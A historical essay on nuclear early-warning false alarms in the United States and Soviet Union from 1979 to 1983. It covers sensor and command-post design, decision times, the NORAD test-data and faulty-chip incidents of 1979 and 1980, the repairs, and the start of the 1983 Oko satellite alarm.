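# Nuclear early-warning false alarms, 1979 to 1983: technical, organizational and structural explanations

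## How missile warning worked and why minutes mattered

Between November 1979 and September 1983, the nuclear early-warning systems of the United States and the Soviet Union several times reported missile attacks that were not happening, though neither side fired anything in response. An early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and alerts the people who can order a response. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none, whether or not anyone believes it. The best-known American false alarms happened on November 9, 1979, when simulated attack data got into a working computer, and on June 3 and 6, 1980, when an electronic component failed. The best-known Soviet false alarm happened on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system signaled several launches from American territory.

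Both countries built these systems to protect their nuclear forces from a surprise attack. With warning, a country can get its bombers off the ground and fire its land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, and an adversary who knows this has less to gain by striking first. Podvig, a Moscow specialist on nuclear forces, says in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994) that warning is stabilizing for this reason. But people have to judge the warning within minutes, and they cannot undo some of the actions they might take in response.

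### From the satellite to the command posts

The American missile warning system had three parts: sensors to detect a launch, computers and communication links to analyze and distribute the data, and command posts where officers decided what the data meant. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written after the June 1980 false alarms.

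The United States deployed the Defense Support Program satellites in the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Their infrared detectors would register the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, whether the missile had left a silo or a submarine. The system then compared the infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches.

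Radar came next. If a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) was fired off the east or west coast, a large Pave Paws radar would detect it within minutes of launch. Two older radars in Florida did the same for the Gulf of Mexico. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a long-range missile based in a silo on land, took several minutes more to come within range. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England would detect it first. One further radar could track the warheads near the end of their flight.

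Satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, while radars detect the echo from a solid object. Checking a warning with both is known as dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater call it a fundamental feature of the system's design. It is useful because the two kinds of sensor have different weaknesses. Some natural phenomena in the atmosphere or on the ground look like a missile plume to an infrared detector, but they do not give a radar the track of an object flying toward North America. An old rocket body falling out of orbit can give a radar a plausible track, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts a radar error of this kind on October 3, 1979, when the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a space object as an SLBM. Because the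 check compares one sensor with another, it cannot by itself catch an error that enters further down the chain, after the sensors have worked correctly.

The underground command post of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, was further down the chain, in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Its computer system was called 427M. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes three segments of the system. The first received, processed and displayed missile warnings and reports of nuclear detonations. The second tracked every human-made object in orbit. The third formatted and routed all messages entering or leaving the complex, with one computer working on live data and another running as a backup. GAO considered this communications segment the most critical because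 everything else depended on it. NORAD sent out each warning message with a statement of how confident it was in the warning.

Three other command posts received those messages. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles, had its post at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, and its alternate was at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

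Data from different sensors reached these posts by different routes, which matters a good deal for the American cases. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars fed all four posts directly. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of any submarine attack, so a duty officer at SAC could compare two displays, one computed directly from the sensor data and one from NORAD. Every other sensor, including BMEWS, fed only NORAD, so SAC and the Pentagon had only NORAD's version of what those sensors detected.

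NORAD also had to show that its lines were open, so it constantly sent filler messages over the circuits that would carry a real warning. Until they were changed after the June 1980 alarms, these messages had the format of an actual attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles.

### Three levels of conference call

A sensor that never misses a launch will also respond to many things that are not launches. Hart and Goldwater describe balancing sensitivity against clutter as a standing problem. The four posts opened a formal conference call whenever there was a sign of a threat, or merely ambiguous data. The lowest level of call, the missile display conference, took place many times a week.

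At that level the duty officers compared the information they had. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous or about sensor changes that might produce odd readings. They held another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first six months of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. The posts therefore evaluated a possible attack roughly every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. The commander of NORAD closed each conference by judging whether the data showed a threat.

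If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in people well above the duty officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. They worked out what the threat was and ordered first steps to help the forces survive it. In the June 3 alarm, for example, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff, as was normal at this level of conference. Commanders could keep control from this aircraft if they lost their headquarters.

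Events that reached the threat assessment level were rare. Hart and Goldwater count four from January 1979 through June 1980: the Mount Hebo error, the November 1979 alarm, a Soviet training launch of four missiles in March 1980 that included one with an unusual path, and the alarm of June 3. GAO lists a fifth, for June 6. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, places the June 6 alarm below the threat assessment level, so the count of four is probably right.

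The memorandum also notes that some SAC crews started their engines on June 6 anyway. SAC's duty officer at the time had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, so the bombers could begin getting ready without a threat assessment conference. The level of conference determined who was on the telephone, but not every action had to wait until the right people had joined.

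The top level was the missile attack conference, which brought in all the senior officials, including the president. On this call, the president could have had to decide whether to retaliate. Nobody had convened one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported.

### The clock

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A submarine can fire from much closer, and according to Podvig, a satellite could give 15 to 20 minutes' warning of an SLBM on a standard trajectory. Ground radar gives less warning because it cannot detect a warhead below its horizon. A radar on the territory under attack gives about 10 minutes. The United States gained time by placing the BMEWS radars closer to the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive gives their warning time as 15 minutes, and Podvig gives it as up to 20.

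| Sensor | Minutes of warning, land-based missile | Minutes of warning, submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| American satellites | about 30 | 15 to 20 |
| BMEWS radars in Greenland, Alaska and England | 15 to 20 | – |
| Other radars on American territory | about 10 | possibly less |
| Soviet satellites in 1983 | about 30 | not covered |
| Soviet radars | about 10 | possibly less |

Only part of the warning time is available for making a decision. The sensors need time to register the launch, NORAD needs time to assess it, somebody has to reach the president, and once he has decided, the forces need time to act. Only the last of these has a published figure. A 1975 study for Project RAND, which the National Security Archive summarizes, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision to launch. Subtracting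 those seven minutes from 30 leaves 23 for all the earlier steps, including the decision. If the president wants the BMEWS radars to confirm the satellite warning first, only 8 to 13 minutes are left. A submarine attack on the missile fields leaves the same 8 to 13 minutes, even when the satellites detect it at once. These figures are subtractions from round numbers, and they overstate the time to decide because they allow nothing for detection, analysis or reaching the president.

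Submarines also worried planners because SLBMs could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts before the ICBMs arrived. After that, the country would depend on whatever had taken off in time. The warning system might therefore work at full strength for much less time than an ICBM took to arrive.

Officials disagreed about whether this was enough time. In 1961 Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, assured Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes would suffice to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order, and launch every alert bomber and some of the missiles. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff in the late 1970s, was less comfortable after the Pentagon's command center called him at four in the morning to say that a warning system had detected an SLBM off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm, but according to the National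 Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he later told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes." On the RAND figure, Minutemen could not have got clear of a warhead aimed at their silos in that time even if the president had given the order immediately. One missile would not have threatened the whole force, but a salvo on the same schedule might have.

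### The Soviet system in 1983

The Soviet Union never placed early-warning radars outside its own territory, so it had no equivalent of BMEWS and only about 10 minutes of radar warning. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, the network had radars at six sites by January 1979, from Olenegorsk in the far north to Mishelevka near Irkutsk, but they did not cover every direction. A newer, larger type of radar entered service only in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union also built over-the-horizon radars, which were supposed to detect launches in America directly by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but they worked badly and played no significant part.

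Satellites were meant to provide more warning time. The Soviet system, called Oko, went on combat duty in 1982 and had seven working satellites in September 1983. Its sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space, but not reliably against the surface of the Earth. The designers therefore used elongated orbits, nearly 40,000 kilometers high at their highest point, from which a satellite had a grazing view of the American missile fields past the edge of the planet. Each satellite had the right angle for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. At that angle, direct sunlight or sunlight reflected from clouds could also blind a detector, which is one reason the designers wanted several satellites observing the same area at once. They chose to cover only the ICBM fields because they did not think SLBMs alone could seriously threaten Soviet strategic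 forces.

In principle, Soviet radars could check a satellite alarm, as American radars could, but they would do so later. A satellite alarm would come about 30 minutes before impact and the radars could confirm it only about 10 minutes before impact, so a Soviet officer would have only the satellites' evidence for some 20 minutes. With BMEWS, the corresponding wait was 10 to 15 minutes. Podvig wrote in 1994 that 30 minutes of satellite warning was in theory enough to launch vulnerable missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the satellites did not significantly lengthen the time for a decision, because the Soviet Union had no forward radars. The two statements can be reconciled, because the extra minutes were useful only to a leader prepared to act on satellite warning alone.

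A satellite alarm began at Serpukhov-15, a control center south of Moscow. It then went to the command post of the early-warning army, the main command center of the Air Defense Forces, and finally the General Staff, which ran the Soviet military. Some alarms apparently traveled the whole way automatically, and the human assessments followed. If the General Staff's duty officer considered the alarm valid, he would connect the political and military leaders in a conference call. Podvig believes that this call had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff, though he notes that no reliable source confirms exactly who took part.

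### Getting ready and firing

Survivability measures protect forces or commanders from a possible attack, and people can reverse them. For example, a bomber crew that starts its engines on a false alarm can shut them down, and a bomber in the air can turn back. The commander of SAC had the authority to order such measures for his bombers and tankers. Hart and Goldwater thought he needed it because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape. They also stressed that an attack on the Soviet Union would require a series of further steps that only senior civilian and military leaders could take.

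Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and planners had this in mind from early on. In an analysis from around 1960, which the National Security Archive has published, the National Security Council's planning board questioned whether the United States should ever fire such missiles solely on information from a warning system.

In peacetime, Podvig writes, Soviet strategic forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue what he calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for sending a launch order. Because this command was not itself an order to fire, he thinks the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to issue it.

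Leaders who intend to retaliate must still decide when to launch, and the terms for their options are used inconsistently. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before the attacking warheads arrive. Launch under attack is the American term for launching while an attack is in progress. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of these plans, reported that SAC distinguished them in practice, using launch under attack for a delayed response by commanders who held authority delegated in advance. These commanders had to wait for confirmation, but not until the damage was massive.

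Soviet planners used a similar phrase, launch "from under attack," for a stricter policy that they began moving toward in the early 1980s. Leaders would wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, then fire while the rest of the attack was still coming in. The third posture, riding out an attack, means absorbing the whole strike and retaliating with whatever survives.

A leader who waits for explosions before retaliating cannot start a war because of a faulty circuit or a misread reflection, since no warheads will land. But he has to rely on hardened silos, hidden submarines and communications that keep working under bombardment. A leader who launches on warning depends less on these protections, but he has to trust his sensors, computers and officers to be right the first time. The United States had the technical means to launch on warning from the mid-1970s and the Soviet Union from 1982,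 by Podvig's dating, but this does not establish that either would have done so.

The danger in these alarms may have been technical, caused by defects in hardware, software or sensor design that better engineering would have removed. It may have been organizational, caused by procedures, training and management in the commands that ran the equipment and were supposed to learn from its errors. Or it may have been structural, caused by forces so vulnerable and decision times so short that an error could lead to war even if everyone handled it competently.

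## The NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980

### Before November 1979

The United States had false alarms before 1979. In March 1978, after President Jimmy Carter visited the Pentagon's command center, Brzezinski (1978) told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since the BMEWS radars started up in 1960, the last in December 1976, and that NORAD's commander had reported no confidence in the warning each time. On June 21, 1978, a computer mistake at the radar that tracked warheads near the end of their flight led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, thought an attack had been very unlikely from the start, because that radar should have been one of the last sensors to detect one.

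The alarm of October 3, 1979, came from a real object, a decaying rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar mistook for an SLBM. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski the same day that one of three West Coast radars had predicted, with high confidence, an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have convened a further call, known as NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The absence of an impact was very reliable evidence that the warning was false, but it came only after the warning time had run out.

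### November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays in Cheyenne Mountain falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. A headline on the National Security Archive's page about the alarm gives the number as 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched ballistic missiles. He explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski on November 21 in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

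NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The data came from a test scenario of an attack, but NORAD staff could not tell at once that the warning was false. They began the alerting procedures for a mass raid, and the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference.

The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed features of the warning that a real mass attack could not have had, and NORAD's own staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had registered no launches and the radars had detected no SLBMs. The officers on the call judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody convened a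 missile attack conference. The Archive's headline gives the time as eight minutes and says NORAD concluded then that an attack *was* under way. Everything else in the record contradicts that conclusion, so the headline probably omits the word "no" by mistake.

NORAD still launched ten fighter interceptors, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, without the president or the secretary of defense.

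Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert of bombers and missiles. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. His version deserves more weight than later popular accounts because he gave it in a top secret memo to the president within two weeks of the event. But he also wanted to reassure Carter. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of State Department and White House records, Brzezinski's deputy David Aaron called the memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which he could not work out what had happened.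 Carter wrote on his copy, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

The November 1979 alarm probably involved a tape, but there is no good evidence that anyone at NORAD loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, as the popular story has it. That story goes back to press reports based on Pentagon briefings, and 40 years later UPI (2019) still described the alarm as a "nearly catastrophic blunder" at NORAD. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion. Drawing on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, it reports that software simulating a Soviet attack was testing the 427M computers when the simulated attack somehow passed into the live warning display. On November 28, the State Department similarly told the NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape and that no operator had made an error.

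Nobody established how the data reached the warning system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated." In March 1980 General James Hartinger, then the commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alarm. But in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter after the June alarms, Brown contrasted them with the November alarm, which he attributed to improper test procedures. Both men may have been right, because NORAD was running a test on equipment connected to the live warning system, which made the error possible whatever the final step was.

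Brown first prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. The Pentagon also began to revise its procedures for launching interceptors and command aircraft. The lasting remedy was a separate test site. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. Its Off-Site Test Facility, which had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain, began operating on September 29, 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater.

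### The Soviet protest

American newspapers reported the alarm on November 11. Three days later Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, delivered a message for Carter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed Carter or the secretary of defense.

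Odom took Brezhnev's message for propaganda. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he pointed out that TASS, the Soviet news agency, was taking the same line. He expected a campaign to stir up public opinion before NATO decided in December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and he had drafted a sharp reply. Brown's staff thought a milder draft was much too soft. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, did not want to reply at all, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin next to that view. Shulman also wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

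The sharp version of the reply went out anyway, in part because Vance approved it by accident, according to the National Security Archive. On December 4 a State Department official gave it to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy, a much lower level than Brezhnev had used. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Later that month the Soviet embassy answered that "profound and natural concern" had prompted the message, and that Moscow had not meant to start a polemic. Brezhnev was right on at least one point, since Carter's note on Brown's memo confirms that nobody had told the president promptly.

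### March to May 1980

Brown had told Carter that the new rule on test computers eliminated the possibility of a similar incident, but within four months test data twice more entered the warning system as real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On March 5, technicians ran simulations at a new West Coast Pave Paws radar that was not yet in service. Two went well, but in a third the radar's computer classed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On March 6, during a test of the 427M system, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff attributed this to the operator, but William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, attributed it to a wrong order from the ground station at Buckley in Colorado.

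NORAD opened a missile display conference within minutes in both cases, and no forces reacted. A general monitored each test. For the second, the organizers also notified all participants 72 hours ahead and set up a voice line among them. These precautions failed to keep test data out of the live system, but they prepared people to recognize it. In November, the officers saw the same kind of data and had to work out for themselves what it was.

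The next alarm came from real missiles. At 9:32 p.m. on March 14, Washington time, the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference about Soviet missile launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile, the area in which it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended five minutes later, after officers established that the missiles had come down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference, and NEACP started rolling as the conference began. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. He counted two missiles, but Hart and Goldwater count four. They also date the event to March 15, presumably because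 it was already after midnight in Greenwich Mean Time.

The faulty component behind the June alarms first produced false warnings on May 28. For six seconds, a display at SAC indicated that BMEWS had detected 2,020 missiles, and the display at the alternate command post in Maryland also briefly indicated thousands. The displays at NORAD and the Pentagon remained clear. The officers immediately recognized an anomaly and took no alert action. NORAD started a technical investigation, but its July 1980 talking paper, *3-6 June False Indications*, acknowledges that it was running the same computer configuration again on June 3. The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that the May 28 event had been unknown until Brown's memo was declassified.

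### June 3, 1980

Officials wrote several accounts of the June 3 alarm. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website on Soviet and Russian nuclear weapons, reconstructed the events from these accounts and noted differences between them. The main sequence of events is still clear.

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, a display at SAC indicated that two SLBMs were heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number jumped, to 200 according to the Department of Defense memo. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no indication of any launch. Even so, less than two minutes after the first false display, SAC's controller sent the crews of its alert bombers, tankers and airborne command posts to their aircraft to start the engines. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, defended this to Carter. SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. Because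 they now waited on the ground, he argued, SAC had to raise their readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely.

The display cleared, and SAC's commander had the crews shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen indicated that BMEWS radars had detected 2,020 missiles. SAC had no direct line from those radars and could not check the report against them. It did have a direct line from the satellites, which had registered nothing, although they should have detected 2,020 launches well before any radar did.

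Twelve minutes after the first false display, 200 missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screen too. (NORAD's talking paper lists some missiles, classed as no threat, on that screen a few minutes before SAC's first display.) The senior duty officer opened a missile display conference. The screen soon showed 220 ICBMs, all supposedly landed already. The officer then convened a threat assessment conference, although by that time all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

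By then the NEACP crew had already begun an automatic emergency launch after the first notification, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown after Carter had read it. NEACP had taxied into position before the Pentagon's watch officer told the crew to hold. The Pacific Command's airborne command post did take off, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had set the launch in motion and nobody stopped it. The plane stayed up for several hours. NORAD did not alert its interceptors this time. *The New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had received word, but Brown's memo and the Senate report mention neither.

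The officers had good reasons to disbelieve the warning, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. Brown put the time it took to recognize the alarm as false at two to three minutes. The threat assessment conference still did not close until 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. Much of that time was spent looking for the source of data that kept changing. The talking paper indicates that NORAD turned off its outgoing data for a few minutes during the search. The Atlantic Command added to the confusion by mistakenly reporting SLBM indications of its own.

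Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and why the displays had shown missiles. Brzezinski replied the next day, in *Missile Warning Incident*, that the systems were connected but that the connection had apparently not caused them to fail together. The Pentagon did not yet know why the missiles had appeared.

### How zeros became 2s

Each channel of NORAD's computer system ended in a small communications computer, which Hart and Goldwater call a multiplexer. It put the results of the analysis into messages for the other command posts. It also produced the filler messages that checked the lines, which normally contained zeros for the numbers of SLBMs and ICBMs.

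The investigators traced the June alarms to a failed integrated circuit in this small computer, a type 74175 chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. The failure replaced some of the zeros with 2s. A 74175 stores four binary digits, or bits. In binary, zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. Hart and Goldwater do not describe the failure at this level, but one bad bit would explain why the digit was so often a 2.

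The size of the false attack depended on where the 2 appeared. In a three-digit space, 002 meant two missiles and 200 meant two hundred. With four digits, one stray 2 could produce 2,000 missiles, and two could produce 2,020. The chip failed at random, so the posts that received bad messages and the spaces where the 2s appeared both varied. SAC's screen could show hundreds of missiles while the Pentagon's showed none. Changing zeros to 2s cannot produce two of the figures in the Department of Defense memo, 9,000 missiles at the alternate command post on May 28 and 6 at the Pentagon on June 6. They may be copying errors, since the NORAD talking paper gives 200, 2,000 and 2,020 as typical counts for the three events.

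NORAD could not see any of this because its own display received the results of the analysis by a route that bypassed the small computer, and the command post had no screen for its outgoing messages. When SAC called to ask about the missiles, the officers at NORAD were looking at correct data while their equipment was sending SAC incorrect data.

The filler format made the fault much more dangerous. To check the line, NORAD constantly sent an attack report with the missile counts set to zero, so the faulty chip could produce a false report of an attack when no sensor had detected anything. If the line check had contained no missile counts, the same wrong bit would have garbled a routine message, and somebody would have reported a bad line.

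### June 6 and the search for the fault

After June 3, NORAD's engineers installed software meant to catch the error and stop false data from going out. Then they set up the computers as they had been on June 3 and waited for the error to recur. According to Hart and Goldwater, it recurred at 3:38 p.m. on June 6. The software failed to stop it, and the computers were still connected to the other command posts.

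SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, again attributed to BMEWS, and within seconds screens at the Pentagon and the alternate command post also showed false missiles. SAC's crews went to their aircraft and started the engines for the second time in four days. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display. The White House memo records that NEACP did not move this time.

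Two more records are evidence against GAO's listing of a threat assessment conference on June 6. Brown's memo, written the next day, and NORAD's talking paper both report a missile display conference and no higher-level one.

The records also seem to conflict about whether NORAD reproduced the failure. Hart and Goldwater write that it did so on June 6. Yet on July 12 Brown told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again when NORAD tested it. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed where the first succeeded. Or the two statements may concern different tests. On June 6 the engineers got the whole system to fail again, which narrowed the search to one channel and its small computer. Brown was referring to the suspected chip, and an intermittent fault can disappear when technicians remove a part to test it.

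Nobody observed the chip failing. By mid-June the Pentagon's task force had identified a "suspect integrated circuit" without being completely certain. Ford Aerospace, a contractor, later concluded with NORAD's engineers that the 74175 was the cause. Several laboratories examined the tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as the reason for the failure, so the physical defect remained unexplained. The evidence for a fault in that small computer is strong, because all three events happened in the same configuration and NORAD avoided the problem by switching to equipment that did not use it. The evidence that this particular chip was at fault is weaker, and citing its 46-cent price makes the diagnosis sound more exact than it was.

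### The repairs

NORAD first stopped using the faulty path by switching to its backup computer at the end of the June 6 incident. The backup had entirely different hardware and software, and the Joint Chiefs temporarily made it the main source of NORAD's messages. The switch left NORAD without some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a special telephone line open around the clock so officers could tell each other directly when a display was false. This arrangement, called Voice Tell, had begun after June 3.

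The later changes dealt with particular weaknesses that the alarms had exposed.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Line checks had the format of an attack report | New line checks carried only the status of the line |
| Nothing confirmed that an outgoing message matched the data behind it | Software traced each message through its preparation, and error-detecting codes checked it from end to end |
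| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A new display showed outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded if one reported an attack |
| SAC alerted its crews on any indication of attack | SAC's duty officer first compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors |
| Engineers tested software on the live system | NORAD moved testing to the Off-Site Test Facility |

The error-detecting code was a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a 0 has become a 2 on the way, the results no longer match and the receiver can reject the message.

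Under the new procedures in NORAD's talking paper, SAC would alert its forces only after NORAD had reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or when data directly from the sensors supported it. Neither condition held on June 3, so SAC would not alert its forces in a repeat of that day's events. The rules took some time to settle. *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense progress report dated June 14 and declassified in January 2025, mentions a June 12 message clarifying the interim procedures.

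The engineers also audited more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires in the rest of the system. They corrected the wiring errors they found, and specialists rewired the power supplies. One device on an alternate route for warning data had been in use for 20 years, and NORAD did not expect a permanent replacement until March 1983.

There was some doubt in the White House about leaving the matter to the military. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up a commission immediately because he thought the Joint Chiefs and SAC should not review the problems alone. The Pentagon did bring in outside computer specialists, but for its own task force.

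*What Went Wrong*, a summary of GAO's audit, concludes that the new message format and error checks should prevent alarms like those of June 1980. This claim is narrower than the one Brown made after November, and more credible because the repairs addressed a fault that engineers had largely traced. Brown had also become more cautious, warning Carter in July that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

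### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff and later secretary of defense, heard it from Brzezinski and told it in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

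Gates ended the story by explaining that somebody had put military exercise tapes into the computer. This points to November 9, 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also dates the call to November. Kimball's version of nearly the same article, published days later, dates the call to June 3, 1980.

Most details of the Brzezinski story fit the June alarm better. The June 3 alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Brown's memo gives no hour for the November alarm, and the "3 a.m." in later accounts of it may come from the Brzezinski story. The June alarm went on for half an hour. In November the officers dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, which is very little time for three telephone calls with decisions in between. SAC's crews started their engines in June, while Brown maintained that nobody had activated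 nuclear-armed aircraft in November. The second figure in the story, 2,200, consists entirely of 2s and 0s, like the numbers the faulty equipment was producing, though the first figure, 250, does not.

A note by Odom, which the National Security Archive quotes in another headline ("I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie"), places him on the Pentagon's conference call that night but does not establish that he woke Brzezinski. Brzezinski's memos to Carter and Brown over the next two days do not mention such a call either. Gates was retelling someone else's memory years later, and that memory may have combined the exercise data of November with the night of June 3, and perhaps with Odom's real four o'clock call of October 1979. If the call took place roughly as Gates describes it, June 3 is the more likely date.

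The date of the call to Brzezinski also affects the account of the November alarm. *The New York Times* reported at the time that nobody had considered the warning urgent enough to notify top officials. The National Security Archive concluded in 2012 that the newspaper's sources had misled it, because Brzezinski had received a call. If that call came in June 1980, it is not a reason to doubt the newspaper's report.

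## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported missile launches from the United States. In the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the satellites and radars were working correctly, and officers dismissed the attacks shown on their displays by checking them against those sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the Soviet satellite control center that night, could not do the same, because no other Soviet sensor could yet have detected a missile. He had to judge the report mostly on whether it made sense.

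### How Oko looked for missiles

An Oko satellite circled the Earth twice a day on a tilted orbit whose lowest point was about 600 kilometers above the ground. According to Podvig, it carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimeters across and an infrared sensor. Several smaller telescopes probably gave the operators a second channel, with a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. The satellite sent its images in real time to Serpukhov-15, Petrov's control center, about 70 kilometers southwest of Moscow.

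Near the top of its orbit, high over northern Europe, the satellite looked across the Earth's edge at a grazing angle and could detect a rising missile against black space. Podvig calculates that this worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizontal, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. At a higher angle, the satellite would have seen the plume against the Earth.

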